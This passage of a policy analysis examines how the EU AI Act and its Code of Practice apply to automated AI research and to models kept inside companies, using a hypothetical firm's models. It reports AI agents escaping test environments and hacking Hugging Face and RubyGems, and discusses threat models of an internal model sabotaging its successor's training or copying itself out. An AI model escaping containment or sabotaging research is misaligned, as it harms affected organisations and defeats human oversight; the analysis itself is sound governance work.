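Some of these thresholds measure the model, while others measure the company's progress. The Code's tiers must be based on model capabilities, although they may include other metrics, so Anthropic's test of doubled progress could not serve as a tier on its own. This limits how well the Code can deal with faster AI research, because many models and people contribute to the pace of research, and a speedup may not come from any single model.

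Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a combined factor of nine. A year at double the pace would bring a factor of 81 (9 × 9). The company compares its progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the difference, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

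Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold became a public question in late 2026. In August, Anthropic estimated from leading indicators that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

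On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said the model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing concerns the company's direction. But the filing did not identify the future models or quantify the expected acceleration, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

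Under the Code, Anthropic could still treat Mythos 5.2 as below the threshold. But Measure 4.2 also requires action when risks are likely to become unacceptable soon, so the company's own expectation would be hard to ignore. The AI Office can see more than investors can, because signatories may redact the Office's copy of a Model Report only where national security law requires it.

Anthropic is not committed to stopping when a model meets the threshold. The first version of its policy committed it to pausing if adequate safeguards were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The current version promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. It also lets the company justify going ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks. The Code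 neither endorses nor rules out that argument. However, it requires companies to show that the risks from their own models are acceptable, and those risks do not become acceptable because a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

### The case for flexibility

Automated research is hard to measure, which is a good reason not to write a fixed threshold into the Code. Anthropic introduced its first threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and has since replaced and reworded it. In its July 2026 changelog, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the drafters had copied a company's threshold into the Code in July 2025, they might well have chosen one that the company has since abandoned.

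But flexibility also lets a company change a threshold as it gets close to crossing it. Anthropic's July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company had a reason for this, since the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement. However, the revision took effect a week before the date by which METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

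OpenAI's judgement of whether it has crossed its own risk thresholds has also drawn criticism. After its agent's reported hack of Hugging Face in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the hack did not show a Critical cyber capability, OpenAI "needs to say much more about what's going on" (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). His criticism concerned cyber offence, but OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has crossed its self-improvement thresholds.

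The drafters could rely on companies partly because many already had relevant policies. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most measures. These passages show that the measures were familiar to companies, but not that companies carried them out, and the final text differs from the draft. The same caution applies to METR's sample framework, which turns the draft into company rules.

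Flexible tiers also depend on companies meaning the same thing by loss of control. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research say existing definitions vary so much in scope and timescale that they hinder assessment, and propose grading cases by severity and duration. OpenAI has signed the Code, but its framework adds to the Code's definition any autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If an agent stole a small sum and staff then shut it down, that could count as loss of control at OpenAI but not at a company that used only the Code's wording.

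As a compromise, the Code could require at least one tier based on research ability but let each company choose the test and the level. Companies could keep improving their measurements, and the AI Office could see when a model moved from assisting researchers to replacing them. In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs recommended that the office continually issue guidance on how to comply as AI develops. That guidance could recommend such a tier without waiting for the Code to be revised.

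## Models used only inside the company, and what the AI Office can enforce

Companies automate AI research inside their laboratories, often with models stronger than the ones they sell. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from Apollo Research, that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. During such a period, few people outside the company can examine the model.

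The period when a model is used only inside the company could become permanent. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026), who spoke to more than two dozen sources, reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, offer narrower products, or stop training stronger models, but these are not company plans. Keeping a model in-house would stop customers from misusing it, but the model could still sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

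The choice also has legal consequences, because most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market.

### The exclusions and the Commission's reading

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other software and tools. A research agent with access to a company's code is an AI system built on a model.

| Provision | Effect |
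|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, it also applies to companies that "put into service" a system, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. |
| Article 2(6) | The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. |
| Article 2(8) | The Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. |
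| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. |
| Recital 97 | The duties should not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes, unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. |

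The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the Act broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training stage, which gives it general abilities. Anything the company later develops from that run counts as the same model, and the company must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks throughout its lifecycle. The guidelines also include an example in which a company places a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. This goes further than recital 97, which covers only when the duties should not apply.

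The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### A model both sold and used in-house

Halden, the hypothetical company from the previous section, sells its model H4 in the EU and also uses it to write the training code for H5. The Act covers H4. Article 3(63) excludes research models only until they reach the market, and Article 2(6) does not apply because Halden did not build H4 only for scientific research. Under the guidelines, the copy Halden's researchers use is the same model as the one customers use, even if it has more tools and fewer safeguards.

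Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and use, whoever is using it. Halden's best counterargument is that recital 97 exempts purely internal processes "in any case", so Halden's duties should cover customers' use of H4 but not its own. This argument is weak because a recital cannot remove a duty that an article imposes.

Some critics say the Code leaves out internal models, but their argument does not apply to H4. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos in AI Frontiers, makes this criticism only of models "trained and used exclusively for internal AI research and development".

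### An unreleased version of a model due for sale

Suppose Halden's researchers use H5 for four months before its release. H5 comes from a new pre-training run, so it is a new model that Halden has not yet placed on the market. If H5 were a further-trained version of H4, the two would count as one model under the guidelines, and Halden's duties would continue.

On the strict reading, Halden has few duties for H5 during those months. Article 3(63) excludes H5 from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) exempts the work on it. Halden would need its risk assessment ready for the release, but the AI Office could not intervene before then. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. Gori also says that experts have not agreed on how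 the office can use its powers against a model that a company is still testing.

The stronger case is that the Act covers models used only inside the company. The duty to notify the Commission of a model can arise before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. Article 55 also lists development as a source of risk. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

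The case for coverage is weakest on Article 2(8), which exempts development work without mentioning any lifecycle. Pistillo answers that the article exempts research on a model before the company starts using it, but not research done by the model. On this view, the exemption ends when H5 starts work as a research agent. Halden could reply that H5's work on H6 also counts as development work, because H6 is not on the market either. That argument would let each unreleased model build the next without the exemption ever ending, which is a good reason to reject it.

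Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident does not fit this definition well, because it involved an agent escaping from a test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the incident to an "internal-only research model".

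Even if the Act covers H5, the Code requires little during those four months. Halden must run lighter tests throughout, but it needs to complete a full risk assessment only before the release. If Halden then decides that H5 is too dangerous to sell and never releases it, the legal case that the Act covers H5 becomes weaker. A company's duties could therefore be least certain for a model it considers too dangerous to sell, which is the situation the staff in the Axios report are debating.

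### A stronger model that Halden never sells

Suppose Halden trains a stronger model, R1, and never sells it. R1 designs experiments and writes training code for H6, which Halden sells in the EU.

AI Frontiers argues that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, and calls the omission of internal models "a crucial gap" for loss-of-control scenarios. The wording of Article 2(1)(a) supports this reading, because it applies the Act to companies that put AI systems into service but not to companies that put models into service. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" lead to the same result.

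This argument is strongest for a model that does pure research and contributes to nothing the company sells. It is weaker for R1, because R1's work goes into a commercial product. AI Frontiers also published its commentary six days before the Commission's guidelines, which count using a model for some internal processes as placing it on the market.

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. Under the guidelines, one way R1 could fall in scope is if its work is essential to providing H6. Halden could argue that H6 runs without R1 once training is over, and that people could have written the same code more slowly. The AI Office could reply that H6 would not exist in its present form without R1. The office's argument gets stronger as automation advances. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of the merged code,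 it is hard to call the model's work inessential.

Pistillo finds an argument based on recital 97 more persuasive. R1 needs tools and access to code to do research, so Halden has to build it into an AI system. Under the recital, R1 counts as placed on the market when Halden puts that system into service for its own use. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

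This argument has two weaknesses. It relies on a recital to fill a gap that lawmakers left in Article 2(1)(a). It also requires use "in the Union", so Halden might avoid the rule by letting only its staff in California use R1. The Act covers systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU, but that provision does not mention models.

Halden could also claim the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). Pistillo suggests separating science from product development partly by scale and purpose, as EU chemicals law does. A small model that researchers train to study deception would count as science, while work on improving the training of commercial models would not. The comparison with chemicals law is imperfect because science can also be very large, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research as scientific. But Article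 2(6) requires science to be the "sole purpose", which Halden could hardly show while selling what R1 helped to build.

Coverage would be more likely if Halden made H6 by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason to interpret "model" broadly, so the office could argue that R1 and H6 are one model. However, the guidelines' annex says the larger model may or may not be the same model as the one under assessment.

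The wording of the articles favours Halden in this case, and the guidelines favour the AI Office. Even if Halden won, it would still have to assess the risks of H6, including any flaw R1 might have introduced, but not the danger of R1 escaping.

California's Senate Bill 53 avoids this uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to address catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, whether or not they ever sell those models.

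### The powers of the AI Office

The AI Office has had three main powers since 2 August 2026:

- **Article 91:** it can demand documents and information from the provider.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate a model itself, either because the documents do not show whether the provider complies or to investigate systemic risks.
- **Article 93:** it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

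The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may set a lower fine if the provider has carried out commitments under the Code. According to AI Frontiers, the fines are unlikely to deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Losing access to the EU market would probably hurt them more.

These powers apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, so whether the AI Office can use them against an internal model depends on the same dispute over scope. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before their release, which would help with H5. A recall would not affect R1, because Halden does not sell it. An order to reduce risk could work if the Act covers R1. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should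 clarify which measures they could require, and suggested restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. He also warned that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another.

If the Act does not cover R1, the AI Office could still ask how Halden checked R1's contributions to H6, and restrict sales of H6 if the answers were poor. Halden could respond by improving those checks without making R1 itself any safer.

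The European Commission applies the later deadline of 2 August 2027 to the entire lifecycle of any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission's broad view of what counts as a single model therefore also helps companies, because a version finished in 2026 could get the extra time if it came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in July 2025. A model from a new pre-training run would not get the extra time.

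### The first requests and investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

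Soares says the requests focused on protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release. That list does not include internal use or loss of control. Questions about security and external testing could still produce relevant evidence, and the additional questions on Article 55 may have gone further. But monitoring after release would reveal little about a model that never leaves the company.

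The incidents of 2026 may force a decision on scope before the requests do. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, according to Soares. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If those models were not yet on the market, the Commission must believe that the reporting duty applies during testing. That would support coverage of H5, although no court has ruled on this.

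Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An attack on another company is likely to come to light because the victim can report it, but if R1 sabotaged H6's training, Halden might be the only one to know.

### Staff, foresight and access to laboratories

The AI Office may have too few people to find such problems. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a July 2025 statement on the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter endorsed a proposal for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. The figures of 36 and 100 may describe different units, so they do not establish a shortfall of 64. But the European Commission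 was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The chairs also wanted a foresight unit of people with strong technical records in frontier AI. They had found that the office's staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines and that no one was responsible for following developments at the frontier. Following them matters because internal models may be months ahead of public products. The office now does some of this work, including a stocktaking in November 2026 that covered the automation of AI research. According to Mätzler, it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

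The chairs also asked for regular updates of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Automated research can change a lot in two years; Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in less time than that. An update could add clearer duties for the period before release, but it could not extend the Act to R1 if the Court of Justice decided that the Act did not cover it.

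Employees may be the office's best source of information about internal models. The chairs asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, and Mätzler reports that the office has since launched a whistleblower tool. The Axios report shows that many people inside the companies have concerns and are willing to talk about them. The office could learn from a tip which documents to demand, but it would still need to establish that the Act covers the model.

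*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a more direct solution, Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams could watch a model like R1 at work and notice changes that a six-monthly report would miss. But the power to evaluate a model under Article 92 does not include stationing staff permanently in a company's offices, and many of the leading laboratories are in the United States. The proposal would therefore probably need new legislation or the companies' consent.

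Companies may agree to give outside evaluators access, but their consent is unreliable. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena also argues that access is not enough while companies decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements, so that it can compare their choices. For a company like Halden, the list could include the decision to let an unreleased model work on its successor.
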